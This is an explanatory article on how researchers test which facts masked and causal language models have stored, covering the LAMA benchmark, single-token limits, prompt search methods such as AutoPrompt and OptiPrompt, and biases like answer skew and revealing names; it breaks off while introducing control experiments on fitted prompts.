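# Masked and causal language models as tests of factual knowledge

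## What it means to test which facts a language model knows

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict words by training on very large amounts of text. Safavi and Koutra (2021) point out in *Relational World Knowledge Representation in Contextual Language Models* that ordinary training text such as Wikipedia contains many database-like assertions, so a model trained on enough of it should pick some of them up. For example, a model trained on the sentence "Kampala is the capital of Uganda" often enough will tend to pair the city with the country, even though nobody gave it a list of capitals.

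Finding out which facts a language model knows is hard because a trained network contains no list of facts that researchers could read. Instead, they query the model and check its answers. *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2019) started much of this work with LAMA, a collection of fill-in-the-blank sentences. This format suited the models of the time, which learned by filling in blanks. Most models now learn by continuing text, and researchers mostly test them by asking questions.

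### Tokens and the two training objectives

A language model handles text as tokens, which can be whole words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. A tokenizer splits the text using a fixed vocabulary that the developers settle before training. Vocabularies differ a good deal between models. Google's text model DiffusionGemma has a vocabulary of 262,144 entries, according to *Audio-Native Speech Recognition with a Frozen Discrete-Diffusion Language Model* (2026). *Why Advanced Encoders Lag on Sparse Retrieval?* (2026) moved ModernBERT to the vocabulary of its ancestor BERT and found that only 56.4% of BERT's entries were already in ModernBERT's vocabulary. So "Kampala" may be one token for one model and two or three for another, and a test with room for exactly one token will treat those models differently.

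Suppose, to keep things simple, that each of the six words in "Kampala is the capital of Uganda" is one token.

A causal language model learns to predict each next token from the text before it. GPT, Llama and Gemma are models of this kind. At every position the model gives a probability to each token in its vocabulary, and training adjusts the weights (the network's internal numbers) so that the true next token becomes more probable. The usual penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the true token received. If the model gives "Uganda" a probability of 0.5, the penalty is about 0.69; at 0.9 it falls to about 0.11. Multiplying the predictions together gives the probability of the whole sentence, where the upright bar means "given":

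p(sentence) = p(Kampala) × p(is | Kampala) × … × p(Uganda | Kampala is the capital of)

A masked language model learns to restore hidden words using the text on both sides. BERT, RoBERTa and ModernBERT are the best-known examples. During training, a program replaces randomly chosen tokens with blanks and penalises the model in the same way as before, but only for its predictions at the blanks. BERT's training hid 15% of the tokens, or about one in a six-token sentence.

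| Kind of model | Text it receives | Token it must predict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Causal | Kampala | is |
| Causal | Kampala is the capital | of |
| Causal | Kampala is the capital of | Uganda |
| Masked | ____ is the capital of Uganda | Kampala |
| Masked | Kampala is the ____ of Uganda | capital |
| Masked | Kampala is the capital of ____ | Uganda |

Given the sentence "Kampala is the capital of Uganda.", masked and causal models are trained to predict the last word from nearly the same context, since the masked model sees only the full stop in addition. For the first word, the masked model is trained to predict "Kampala" with "Uganda" in its context, whereas the causal model has to predict "Kampala" before "Uganda" appears. The causal model is trained to predict the capital from the country only on text that puts the country first, such as "The capital of Uganda is Kampala".

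The share of hidden tokens matters too. At 50% the model might have to work from "____ is ____ capital ____ Uganda", which gives it far less context. Developers have moved well away from the original 15% but do not agree on a replacement. Park, Lee and Kang (2026), in *UltraBERT*, trained masked models on trillions of tokens and found that low shares helped with classifying text and high shares with searching it. They trained their own model on a mixture of 5% and 50%.

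The two objectives also use different kinds of attention, the mechanism by which a network's representation of one token draws on other tokens. Attention runs in both directions in a masked model but only backwards in a causal one, which could otherwise copy the answer from the text ahead. The literature usually calls masked models "encoders" and causal models "decoders"; *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes encoders as inherently bidirectional and decoders as able to look only at past words. Different models normally also differ in size and training data, so Weller, Ricci and colleagues (2025), in *Seq vs Seq*, built the Ettin models, matched pairs that differ only in objective and attention.

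A causal model's predictions multiply into a probability for the whole sentence, but a masked model's do not, because each prediction already uses the words that the others are predicting. This makes the two kinds of model harder to compare. Petroni and colleagues put "language models" in quotation marks when referring to bidirectional models, but kept the name for simplicity.

### Facts as triples

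Most researchers who test a language model's factual knowledge take the facts from a knowledge base, a database that records relations between things. They usually choose Wikidata, the public, collaboratively edited sister project of Wikipedia. Each entry is in effect a fact triple of a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Uganda, capital, Kampala).

To turn triples into text, the tester writes a template for each relation. A template is a sentence with slots for the subject and object, such as "The capital of [X] is [Y]". Filling the first slot with "Uganda" and leaving the second empty produces a test item whose correct answer is already in the database. The same template can produce an item for every country.

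Some facts do not fit any simple database relation. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) gives the example that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. The paper extracts its facts from Wikipedia articles and treats each as a proposition linking two entities by whatever relation the text expresses. This is closer to how facts appear in training text, but making sure each question has a single right answer takes much more work.

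### Three ways to query a model

Researchers use "probing" in two senses. It can mean training a small classifier on a model's internal states, for instance to predict from the representations of two countries whether they share a border. It can also mean querying the model itself with a set of true facts and counting the correct answers. *Give Me the Facts!* (Youssef, Koraş et al., 2023) surveys factual probing mainly in this second sense, which is the relevant one for the three methods below.

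In masked-token probing, also called cloze probing, the tester gives a masked model a sentence such as "The capital of Uganda is ____" and checks which word the model ranks as most probable for the blank. "Kampala" counts as correct and anything else as wrong.

In generative question answering, the tester asks a causal model "What is the capital of Uganda?" and the model writes a reply without access to any documents. A person or program then has to grade the reply, since "Kampala" and "That would be Kampala" should both count as correct.

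Sentence scoring uses a complete sentence for each candidate answer: "The capital of Uganda is Kampala", "The capital of Uganda is Entebbe", "The capital of Uganda is Nairobi". The model passes if it assigns the highest probability to the first sentence, which is the true one. Testers can compute this kind of score for both masked and causal models, so they can use it to compare the two on the same scale.

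### What "the model knows X" can mean

Petroni and colleagues define knowing a fact as successfully predicting the masked object in a sentence that expresses it. By this definition, a model knows the capital of Uganda if it correctly fills the blank in "The capital of Uganda is ____". *Knowledge Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2024) uses a similar definition, in which a model "masters" a piece of knowledge if it can supply the missing part of a record such as "The president of the United States in 2024 is ____".

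A model that completes one sentence correctly may fail when the wording changes. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that puts Berlin in "The capital of Germany is ____" and Hamburg in "The city which is the capital of Germany is called ____". If one correct completion counts as knowledge, this model knows the capital of Germany, though most people would hesitate to say so.

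Saying that a language model "knows" Kampala is the capital of Uganda can refer to at least four different abilities. The model may complete a familiar sentence about Uganda, of the sort it met many times in training. It may answer a direct question. It may pick Kampala out of four options, which is easier because the right name is given and blind guessing succeeds a quarter of the time. Or it may do all of this however the tester words the request, including when the question is reversed ("Kampala is the capital of which country?"). Real models can have some of these abilities without the others. Calderon and colleagues found that models had more trouble answering reversed questions than direct ones, but were no worse at recognising the correct answer among options.

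They use two words where others use one. A model "encodes" a fact if it reproduces it in at least one context that resembles the original training text. It "knows" the fact only if it correctly answers all four questions about it, two wordings in each direction. An answer counts as correct if more than half of the replies that a grader can mark are right. The first standard is deliberately loose, because a single success under favourable conditions is some evidence that the model has stored the fact. It helps to see which standard a given score reflects, though neither is the correct meaning of "know".

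Fierro and colleagues compare the fact tests with five philosophical definitions of knowledge. Most testers loosely follow the view that to know something is to hold a true belief. On this view, a model "believes" that Kampala is the capital of Uganda if it gives that statement high confidence relative to the alternatives. High probability alone is not enough, since models give fairly high probability to almost any grammatical sentence. The definition also requires beliefs to be consistent with one another, a condition that the philosopher Crispin Sartwell insisted on and that fill-in tests do not check. A model that believes Kampala is the capital of Uganda should also believe that Kampala is in Uganda, and should not believe anything that rules out its being the capital.

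The remaining four definitions emphasise justification, a motive of reaching the truth, correct predictions about related matters, or the idea that knowledge is too basic to analyse further. Fierro and colleagues surveyed 100 philosophers and computer scientists, and the two groups preferred different definitions. Safavi and Koutra had already noticed in 2021 that, in practice, researchers each decided for themselves what a model ought to know and so came to different conclusions about whether it did.

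### Why people measure it

The original motive for these tests was partly practical. Petroni and colleagues wanted to find out whether a language model could stand in for a knowledge base, which takes a complicated chain of software to fill and answers only the kinds of query its designers foresaw. Youssef and colleagues add that the facts a model has absorbed help explain how well it does on other tasks. Both aims require comparing models, and a comparison is fair only if every model is tested in the same way. This is difficult when some models fill in blanks and others continue text.

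A second use is to follow a model through training. Weller and colleagues saved 236 intermediate copies of each Ettin model, one for every 8.5 billion tokens of training, and recorded the order of the training text. With copies like these and a fact test, a researcher can narrow down when a model learned a given fact and from which stretch of text. Developers also edit a trained model's weights to change facts, and need to check the result. Fierro and colleagues describe such checks for an edit that changes which team the footballer Lionel Messi plays for. A good edit should also change the league he plays in and the country where he lives, so testers query those as well.

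Reliability is another reason to test what a model knows. Anyone who relies on a model without looking things up has reason to ask how often it gets basic facts wrong. How to fix those errors depends on the sense in which the model doesn't know the fact. If a fact never made it into the weights, Calderon and colleagues argue, the developer needs a larger model or wider training data. If the fact is there but the model fails to produce it, the better remedy is further training after the main run to improve how the model uses what it has stored. An accuracy score alone cannot distinguish the two cases.

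### The models in use today

Modern language models are "by and large" autoregressive, according to *Continuous diffusion language models* (Dieleman, 2026). They generate text one token at a time, predicting each from the tokens before it, as the causal objective trains them to do. Dieleman credits their success to a recipe that scales extremely well. The leading chatbots and coding agents are all autoregressive, so question answering is the natural way to test which facts they know.

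Masked models are still in use. They are small, cheap to run and good at turning text into numbers that other programs can use. Park and colleagues list their uses in search systems that fetch documents for a chatbot, filters that pick out good training text, and reward models, which score a chatbot's replies while it trains. The old ones in particular remain popular. Weller and colleagues report that BERT-base, a model from 2018, had 90 million downloads in March 2025 from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. In mid-June 2026, Hugging Face's *BERT community* page showed 41.8 million downloads of the lower-case version over the previous 30 days. The most downloaded model on the whole site on July 9, 2026 was all-MiniLM-L6-v2, also a small encoder, with 255.4 million downloads, according to Friedman's *Reading Hugging Face's Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets*.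 Downloads count files fetched, often by automated systems, so they are a rough guide to how many people use a model.

Masking has also returned to text generation. *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model* (Kuleshov, Arriola and colleagues, 2026) explains masked diffusion as BERT's training procedure with one main change, which is that the share of hidden tokens varies at random from none to all. This change allows the model to generate text. To produce the Uganda sentence, it would start from six blanks, predict all six words, keep the one or two most probable predictions, and repeat until no blanks remain. Two current model families that work this way are LLaDA, with up to 100 billion parameters (weights), and NVIDIA's Nemotron Diffusion, with up to 35 billion. DiffusionGemma starts from random tokens instead of blanks and revises them.

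These models can write thousands of tokens per second in some cases because they choose many tokens at once. They have not displaced causal models. Liu (2026), in *Unlocking Lossless Speedups in LLMs via Discrete Diffusion*, reports that an 8-billion-parameter model, built on next-token prediction with a diffusion component added for speed, beat both the 26-billion-parameter DiffusionGemma and the commercial diffusion model Mercury 2 on every benchmark. Those benchmarks covered tool use, coding and reasoning over long documents, so they don't show how the two kinds of model compare on plain facts.

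## How masked-token probing works

Petroni and colleagues drew the facts for LAMA (short for "language model analysis") from four sources. Later researchers have mostly used the largest, T-REx, which holds Wikidata triples that a program matched to Wikipedia sentences. LAMA's version of T-REx has 34,039 facts across 41 relations, with at most 1,000 per relation. The other three sources contain facts about births and deaths, common-sense facts, and 305 reading-comprehension questions that Petroni's team rewrote as fill-in sentences.

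### The LAMA test step by step

LAMA turns each triple into a fill-in sentence with a template. Petroni and colleagues wrote the templates by hand, one per relation. For (Uganda, capital, Kampala), the model's answer is the token in its vocabulary with the highest probability of filling the blank:

answer = the token w with the largest p(w | The capital of Uganda is ____.)

A model passes if it gives "Kampala" a higher probability than any other candidate, whether that probability is 90% or 12%.

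Some subjects have several true objects. Kenya has diplomatic relations with many countries, for example, but each LAMA triple contains only one. Petroni and colleagues therefore removed the other valid answers they had on record from the ranking before checking the top token. The form of the answer still had to match the triple exactly. For "English bulldog is a subclass of ____", BERT-large ranked "dogs" first and "dog" third, which counted as wrong because the triple has "dog".

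The usual score is precision at 1, or P@1, the share of facts for which the model ranks the right token first. Testers work it out for each relation and then average over the relations:

P@1 = (1 / |R|) × Σ (correct answers for relation r / facts for relation r)

The sum runs over every relation r in the set R, and |R| is the number of relations, 41 for T-REx. Each relation counts equally, however many facts it has. If a model gets 200 of 1,000 facts right for one relation and 100 of 200 for another, its P@1 is the average of 20% and 50%, or 35%, even though it got only 25% of the facts right overall. P@10 is calculated the same way, but a fact counts as correct if the right token is among the top ten.

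### The original results

BERT-large, the bigger of the two original BERT models, scored 32.3% on T-REx, and BERT-base scored 31.1%. Always giving the most common answer for each relation would score 22.0%, because the answers in some relations are very unevenly distributed. BERT therefore beat a rule that ignores the subject by about ten points. Petroni and colleagues also built a competing system from a relation extractor, a program that turns text into triples. It scored 33.8% when given the sentences that state the facts and generous help with matching names. BERT-large came close to that without any text to consult, which is why the paper attracted so much attention in 2019.

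BERT-large's accuracy varied widely by type of relation. It scored 74.5% on the two one-to-one relations, "capital" and "capital of", 34.2% on many-to-one relations such as place of birth, where many subjects share an object, and 24.3% on many-to-many relations such as shared borders. The right token was among its top ten predictions for around 60% of the facts and among its top hundred for 80%.

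Petroni and colleagues also tested left-to-right models, using each model's prediction at the position just before the blank. This is a small disadvantage when the blank ends the sentence, but a large one in "Patrick Oboya plays in ____ position". BERT's input includes the word "position", while a left-to-right model has to continue "Patrick Oboya plays in", for which a city or a league would be a reasonable guess. Transformer-XL, the better of the two left-to-right models, scored 18.3%. The gap between it and BERT is weak evidence about the training objective, because Transformer-XL was trained on 103 million words and BERT on 3.3 billion. The test left out GPT-1 because its lower-case vocabulary did not fit, and GPT-2 because OpenAI had not yet released the large version.

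### The single-token limit

Each LAMA sentence has one blank that holds one token, so the test can only use facts whose object is a single token. Petroni and colleagues accepted this limit because getting longer answers out of a model requires the tester to make extra choices, such as how to compare a long answer with a short one, and they did not want those choices to affect a measure of knowledge.

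*BEAR* (Wiland, Ploner and Akbik, 2024), which introduces a test that scores whole sentences, reports how many facts have to be discarded when each answer must be a single token. The lower-case version of BERT treats "Togo" as one token, but the version that distinguishes capitals splits it into "To" and "go". The lower-case version splits 27% of the names of 194 UN member countries, the other version 32%, and RoBERTa's tokenizer 88%. When Wiland and colleagues applied roberta-base's tokenizer to LAMA, they had to discard an average of 62.86% of a relation's facts, and all of the facts in the relation between musicians and their instruments. With the multilingual model xlm-roberta-base, they had to discard 31.73% on average.

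To compare several models, testers have to keep only the facts whose object is a single token for every model. Petroni and colleagues also had each model rank only the roughly 21,000 tokens that all their models shared, since a model ranking 800,000 entries has more wrong answers to choose from than one ranking 30,000. Adding a model can shrink the test but never enlarge it. With RoBERTa included, at most about 23 of the 194 country names remain, even if the other models have single tokens for all the others.

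The facts that pass the single-token filter are not a random sample. Tokenizers tend to keep common words whole, and Petroni and colleagues found that BERT-large did better on objects that its training text mentioned more often, so a single-token test probably overstates what the models know. The filter also makes it hard to compare scores from tests of different sets of models. In *AUTOPROMPT*, Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020) cut LAMA down to the facts that both BERT and RoBERTa could attempt, and BERT's score rose from 42.9% to 45.2%.

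### Testing longer answers

Testers can use several blanks in a row when an answer is longer than one token. *X-FACTR* (Jiang, Anastasopoulos and colleagues, 2020) does this in 23 languages, because more than 75% of the facts in its database have objects of more than one token. Supplying the correct number of blanks would give the model a hint, since two blanks rule out every name of one or three tokens. *X-FACTR* therefore tries each sentence with one blank, then two, and so on up to five in English and ten in most other languages. It keeps the version with the highest confidence, measured by adding up the log-probabilities of the tokens the model filled in.

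The tester must also decide how the model fills the blanks. It can fill them all at once in a single run, but it then predicts each blank without using its predictions for the others. In an illustration with three blanks for Barack Obama's profession, this produces "United of president". Filling from left to right, with each prediction using the ones before it, produces "United State President". The model can instead start with the blank it is most confident about, wherever that is. These last two methods need one run per token, and the model can then revise its earlier choices, which takes more runs.

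None of these options worked well. Multilingual BERT, filling all the blanks at once, got 22.4% of English single-token facts right and 5.6% of multi-token ones. The best method for long answers raised the multi-token score to 11.1% but cut the single-token score to 9.3%, and the overall score fell from 13.6% to 10.8%. This seems to happen because a careful search turns up longer phrases to which the model assigns a higher probability than the right word. For "Enrique Iglesias used to communicate in ____", the simple method gave "Spanish" and the elaborate one gave "his own words".

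When Jiang and colleagues gave the model the correct number of blanks, its scores rose by 75% on average across languages, so a good part of its failure came from choosing the wrong length. The choice of whether to divide the confidence by the number of tokens changed one English result from 13.7% to 8.6%. Petroni and colleagues had wanted to keep such choices from affecting the scores.

Some researchers mark answers more leniently instead. *Tracing the Roots of Facts in Multilingual Language Models* (2024) counted partial matches as well as full ones and reported noticeably higher scores. The paper takes this as a sign that fill-in tests are too rigid, because they accept one standard form of an answer while ordinary text uses many. But a partial match can be ambiguous, since "United" fits both the United States and the United Kingdom.

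Kassner, Dufter and Schütze (2021), in *Multilingual LAMA*, dropped free filling and had the model rank a closed list of candidates, a method they call typed querying. For each relation, the list contains every object that appears in that relation's triples. A candidate with l tokens gets a sentence with l blanks, and its score is the average log-probability of its tokens in their places:

score(candidate) = (1 / l) × Σ log p(blank i = token i of the candidate)

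Averaging the log-probabilities of a name's tokens can change which answer wins, compared with adding them. Suppose a model gives a one-token city a probability of 0.2 and the two tokens of another city probabilities of 0.5 and 0.1. With averaging, the first city scores −1.61 and the second −1.50, so the second wins. With adding, the second scores −3.00 and loses. Averaging stops long names from losing merely because they are long.

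The closed list of candidates removes some obstacles that have little to do with knowledge. Given "[X] was born in ____", multilingual BERT tends to predict a year, which is a sensible continuation but the wrong type of answer. Across 53 languages, P@1 on multi-token objects was 0.03 with free filling and 0.17 with the list. Part of that gain comes from an easier question, because the list limits answers to the right type and makes a lucky guess more likely. A random guess is right 5% of the time with 20 candidates and 0.2% of the time with 500, so scores for relations with lists of different lengths are hard to compare.

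Youssef and colleagues also describe a method that passes the masked model's internal representation of the blank to a small generative model, which writes out the whole name. Wiland and colleagues rule out such methods because a test of stored facts should measure only what is in the original weights, and these methods need additional training or a second network.

### Searching for better prompts

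A model's answer also depends on how the tester words the sentence. BERT's first answer was Intel for "DirectX is developed by ____" but Microsoft, the correct answer, for "DirectX is created by ____". In *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2019) replaced the single hand-written template with a search for good ones.

Jiang and colleagues produced candidate prompts in two ways. The first, mining, takes Wikipedia sentences that contain both the subject and the object of a known fact and keeps the words between them, so "Barack Obama was born in Hawaii" becomes "[X] was born in [Y]". When the words that express the relation come before both names, as in "The capital of France is Paris", a grammatical parser finds the phrase to keep. The second, paraphrasing, translates an existing template into German and back, which might turn "shares a border with" into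 "adjoins". The researchers then tested the candidates on Wikidata facts that do not appear in LAMA and kept the most accurate.

Using the best single prompt for each relation raised BERT-base's score from 31.1% to 34.1%, and a weighted combination of prompts raised it to 39.6%. Counting a fact as correct whenever any candidate prompt worked would have given a score of 52.6%, though with around forty attempts per fact, some of those successes would be luck. Even small wording changes could matter, as when replacing "plays in [Y] position" with "plays at [Y] position" raised the score on that relation by 23.2 points.

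The largest gain, 60 points, came from replacing "[X] is affiliated with the [Y] religion" with "[X] who converted to [Y]". Adolphs, Dhuliawala and Hofmann (2021) explain in *How to Query Language Models?* that the triples list religions as nouns, such as "Islam", while the original template calls for an adjective, such as "Islamic". BERT could have encoded the correct religion and still failed because of the form of the word.

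Many of these prompts do not suit left-to-right models, because the blank can fall anywhere, as in "____ released the DirectX". To use the words after the blank, a tester would have to put each vocabulary entry into the sentence and score the result. Jiang and colleagues judged that this would take too much computation and tested only masked models. *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models* (2021) used GPT-style models and dropped every prompt that did not end with the blank.

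AutoPrompt, the method of Shin and colleagues, does not need its prompts to be grammatical. For each relation it places the subject first, then five or seven "trigger" words, then the blank. The search for these words starts from a row of placeholders and improves them step by step:

1. The program runs the model on a batch of known facts and computes the gradient at one trigger position. The gradient shows how a small change to the input there would alter the probability of the right answers.
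2. For each vocabulary entry it multiplies the entry's input vector by this gradient, which gives a cheap estimate of how much that word would help.
3. It takes the most promising words, runs the model with each one in place, and keeps the best.
4. It repeats the process many times, and finally returns the prompt that did best on facts held back from the search.

For the position that an athlete plays, the search produced the prompt "[X] ediatric striker ice baseman defensive [Y]". Several of its words relate to sport, though they don't form a sentence. Shin and colleagues kept proper nouns and any word that was an answer in the training facts out of the prompts, so that a prompt could not simply contain the answer. BERT-base reached 43.3% with seven trigger words. On musical genres, its score rose from 0.75% with the hand-written template to 55.4%. The method needs up to 1,000 known facts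 for each relation and access to the model's weights.

Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, dropped the requirement that a prompt consist of words. A model first turns each token into a vector, which in BERT-base is a list of 768 numbers. Their method, OptiPrompt, puts a few vectors between the subject and the blank and adjusts their numbers by gradient descent, leaving the model's weights fixed. These vectors need not match any word in the vocabulary. The best version starts from the vectors of the hand-written template. It scored 48.6% on LAMA, against 42.2% for AutoPrompt with five trigger words in the same comparison.

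Zhong and colleagues give the P@1 of BERT-base on T-REx by type of relation:

| Prompt | One-to-one | Many-to-one | Many-to-many | All |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Most common answer every time | 1.8 | 23.9 | 22.0 | 22.0 |
| Hand-written template | 68.0 | 32.4 | 24.7 | 31.1 |
| Best single searched prompt (Jiang and colleagues) | 65.0 | 35.9 | 27.9 | 34.1 |
| AutoPrompt, five words | 58.0 | 46.5 | 34.0 | 42.2 |
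| OptiPrompt, from the hand-written template | 59.6 | 54.1 | 40.1 | 48.6 |

Searching for prompts made the results worse on capitals, where "[X] is the capital of [Y]" is already a clear prompt. Zhong and colleagues suspect that only a few prompts work well for that relation and that an automatic search has trouble finding them.

Adolphs and colleagues got similar gains without any search, by placing solved examples of the same relation before the blank. Ten examples with subjects similar to the one under test raised BERT-large's P@1 on T-REx by more than a third, to 44.8%. The gains were largest for ambiguous relations. Without an example, BERT-large predicted that Rodmarton, an English village, was a "farmer". After the example "Nantmor is a village", it assigned "village" a probability of 75.5%, but the example contained that answer. On LAMA's questions about births and deaths, adding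 examples lowered the score from 10.5% to 7.0%.

### The lower-bound reading

The search for better prompts rests on an argument that Petroni and colleagues made in the original paper. A database that stores a fact under the relation "works-for" returns nothing to someone who types "is-working-for". Similarly, a model may know a fact but miss it because the template poorly matches the text it read in training. A wrong answer therefore does not show that the model lacks the fact. If a right answer does show that the model knows it, LAMA's score is a lower bound on the share of facts the model knows. Better prompts then raise that bound, and Jiang and colleagues present their gain from 31.1% to 39.6% as a tighter bound on what BERT knows.

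If probing scores are lower bounds on what models know, it is harder to use them to rank models. A model that knows at least 40% of the facts may still know more than one that knows at least 45%. Shin and colleagues make this point about RoBERTa, which scored 40.0% to BERT's 45.2% on the facts that both could attempt. Prompts can also change the gap between models. ERNIE, a relative of BERT with extra information about named entities, led BERT by one point with the hand-written templates and by 4.2 points with the best combination of prompts that Jiang and colleagues found.

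The argument also requires that correct answers come only from what the model stored in training. A hand-written template adds no facts, though the model may still guess correctly. AutoPrompt and OptiPrompt fit their prompts to hundreds of known facts per relation, and the prompts can pick up patterns in those facts, such as which answer is most common. Zhong and colleagues confirmed this in control experiments, so some of the additional 6.4% of facts that OptiPrompt predicts may not have been stored in BERT.

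## Why a correct fill-in may not show a stored fact

A masked model can fill a blank correctly by guessing, without having stored the fact. A guess can have a good chance of being right when one answer is very common in the test, when the subject's name gives a clue to the answer, or when the template makes a certain word more likely. Masked-token probing scores a lucky guess the same as a stored fact. Other flaws in the method lower the scores of models that have stored the fact. Researchers have measured most of these effects on BERT, using LAMA or a modified version of it.

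### Answers that are too common

"Antarctica" is the right answer to 72% of the items in LAMA's continent relation. Wiland and colleagues attribute this to random sampling from Wikidata, which has entries for many obscure places, including small islands near the Antarctic coast such as Umber Island and Brooklyn Island. Other relations have a similar answer skew, with a few answers correct far more often than the rest. "French" is the answer to 60% of the native-language items, according to Zhong and colleagues. *Take Care of Your Prompt Bias!* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2024) reports that "jazz" is the answer to over 70% of the genre items.

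A model that knows nothing about the places in the continent relation can still score 72% by always answering "Antarctica". If it picked at random from five continents, it would score 20% on average. If it guessed each continent as often as that continent appears among the answers, it would score about 54% (0.72² + 4 × 0.07²), assuming the other 28% of items divide evenly among four continents.

A real model will know some of the answers and guess the rest. If its guess is always the most common answer, and the facts it knows are a fair sample of the whole, then

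score = k + (1 − k) × m

where k is the share of facts it knows and m is the share of items that have the most common answer. With m at 0.72, a model that knows half of the facts scores 86%, and a model that scores 80% knows only 29%. LAMA's overall score averages over 41 relations, so always answering "Antarctica" is worth about 1.8 points of it.

The skew in answers only helps a model that favours the common answer, and BERT has no information about which answer that is. With the handwritten template, BERT-base completed "Snowdon is located in ____" with "Wales", but with the prompts that AutoPrompt and OptiPrompt had fitted to known facts, it answered "Antarctica".

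To remove the skew, Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*, built WIKI-UNI, a test with the same 41 relations in which every answer to a relation is correct equally often. They sampled 50,000 Wikidata triples per relation, dropped the objects that appeared less often than the median, and cut the rest down to the median count. WIKI-UNI has about 70,000 facts, and always giving the same answer for each relation scores only 1.7% on it. Wiland and colleagues object that 7 of the 41 relations hold more than half of the facts. The imbalance matters most when testers pool all the facts into one score. If they average over relations, as LAMA does, the large relations cannot dominate, but the scores for the small ones rest on few facts.

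### Names that give the answer away

Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze (2019), in *E-BERT*, prompted BERT-base for the native language of several French-speaking actors. It predicted "French" for Jean Marais, "Italian" for Daniel Ceccaldi, "Spanish" for Sylvia Lopez and "Albanian" for Orane Demazis. BERT seems to have based its predictions on the names, so its correct prediction for Marais is weak evidence that it had stored any fact about him.

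Poerner and colleagues then removed the items with helpful names from LAMA and called the harder set that remained LAMA-UHN, for "unhelpful names". They used two filters:

1. The string filter drops an item if the answer appears inside the subject's name, as with "Apple Watch" and its maker, Apple. It removed 12% of all items and 81% of those that ask for a manufacturer.
2. The person-name filter has BERT complete "Jean is a common name in the following language: ____", and then the same sentence with "Marais". If "French" is among the top three answers for either name, the item goes. This removed 58% of the native-language items and 56% of those on nationality.

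On T-REx and LAMA's questions about births and deaths taken together, BERT-base scored 29.2% with all the items, 22.3% after the string filter and 20.2% after both filters. BERT-large fell from 30.6% to 23.0%. Another result from the same paper suggests that these drops did not happen just because the remaining facts are harder. Poerner and colleagues made a variant of BERT-base that receives a vector for the person or thing, learned separately from Wikipedia, in place of the name. Its score fell only from 29.1% to 28.2%.

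However, the nine points that BERT-base lost did not all come from guesses. BERT may have stored Marais's native language as well as associating "Jean" with French, and the filter drops the item whether or not it has. The filter also relies on BERT's associations, so it may leave in names that would help a different model. LAMA-UHN still has answer skew. Zhong and colleagues found that always giving the most common answer scores 23.8% on it, more than the 21.8% that BERT-base gets with the handwritten templates.

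### Templates that favour certain answers

A template can make some answers likely even when the model sees no subject. Cao and colleagues measured this by hiding both the subject and the object, as in "____ was born in ____", and recording BERT-large's probabilities at the second blank. In more than half of the relations, these probabilities had a correlation above 0.6 with the model's predictions for real subjects from WIKI-UNI.

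They also compared BERT-large's answers on LAMA with its answers on WIKI-UNI:

| Average over relations (%) | LAMA | WIKI-UNI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Items covered by the five most common right answers | 48.0 | 7.8 |
| Items covered by BERT-large's five most common predictions | 57.9 | 52.2 |
| BERT-large's P@1 | 30.4 | 16.5 |

On WIKI-UNI, five answers can be right for only 7.8% of the items, yet BERT-large's five most frequent predictions made up more than half of its answers, much as they did on LAMA. Cao and colleagues call this "guided guessing", in which the template determines how likely each answer is and the subject shifts those probabilities somewhat, and they conclude that masked models are not reliable sources of facts. But BERT-large's P@1 of 16.5% on WIKI-UNI is still about ten times what a constant answer would get, so it must be using the subject a fair amount.

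A template's bias toward certain answers also explains part of the gain from prompt searches. Cao and colleagues measured the KL divergence, or how much two probability distributions differ, between a prompt's predictions without a subject and the distribution of LAMA's correct answers. The divergence was 12.3 for the handwritten templates, 10.4 for mined prompts and 10.3 for AutoPrompt's, while P@1 was 30.4%, 39.5% and 40.4% respectively. Some of the higher-scoring prompts don't express the relation. For the city where someone worked, replacing "[X] used to work in [Y]" with "[X] was born in [Y]" raised P@1 from 11.0% to 40.3%.

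Xu and colleagues tried to subtract the lean. They ran the model once with the subject and once with a blank in its place, and took the difference between its internal vectors at the answer position:

corrected vector = vector with the subject − vector without the subject

The model's output layer then turns the corrected vector into an answer. When the subject is left blank in "____ is affiliated with the ____ religion", BERT-base gives "Christian" a probability of about 90% for the second blank. It also answers "Christian" for Albanians, but after the correction it answers "Muslim", which is the answer in LAMA.

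With a fixed list of candidates for each relation, the correction lowered BERT-base's LAMA score from 37.1% to 32.4% for the handwritten templates and from 49.7% to 34.1% for OptiPrompt, which cut OptiPrompt's lead from 12.6 points to 1.7. On WIKI-UNI, where a bias towards common answers helps little, the correction raised the scores from 20.0% to 24.2% for the handwritten templates and from 23.1% to 25.7% for OptiPrompt. So the bias inflates scores on a skewed test and also hides some facts that the model has.

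### What examples and added text contribute

Cao and colleagues put ten randomly chosen examples of the same relation before each LAMA sentence, leaving out any example that contained the right answer. BERT-large's P@1 rose from 30.4% to 36.2%. To find out why, they ranked the right answer only against candidates of its own type, such as cities against other cities. In this ranking, the right answer moved up for 33.1% of the items, did not move for 35.5% and moved down for 31.5%, which is about what chance would produce. The examples mostly helped BERT-large choose the right type of word. For country of citizenship, where P@1 rose by 43 points, every corrected answer had previously been of the wrong type.

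For each item, Cao and colleagues retrieved a document about the subject and placed its first paragraph before the sentence, which raised P@1 to 41.4%. The whole gain came from the 45% of items whose paragraph contained the answer, where P@1 rose from 34.8% to 64.1%. On the other items, it fell from 25.4% to 23.3%.

When the answer was blanked out wherever it appeared in the paragraphs, P@1 was still 35.7%. Most of the remaining gain came from items where BERT-large could restore the blanked-out answer from the rest of the paragraph. A score with added text therefore reflects both how well the model reads and what it has stored.

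### Prompts that learn the answers

AutoPrompt and OptiPrompt fit their prompts to known facts that do not appear in LAMA. Researchers had assumed that fitting prompts to these facts could not help a model answer the test questions, since knowing that Dante was born in Florence doesn't help anyone work out where John Donne was born. Zhong and colleagues tested this assumption with control experiments.

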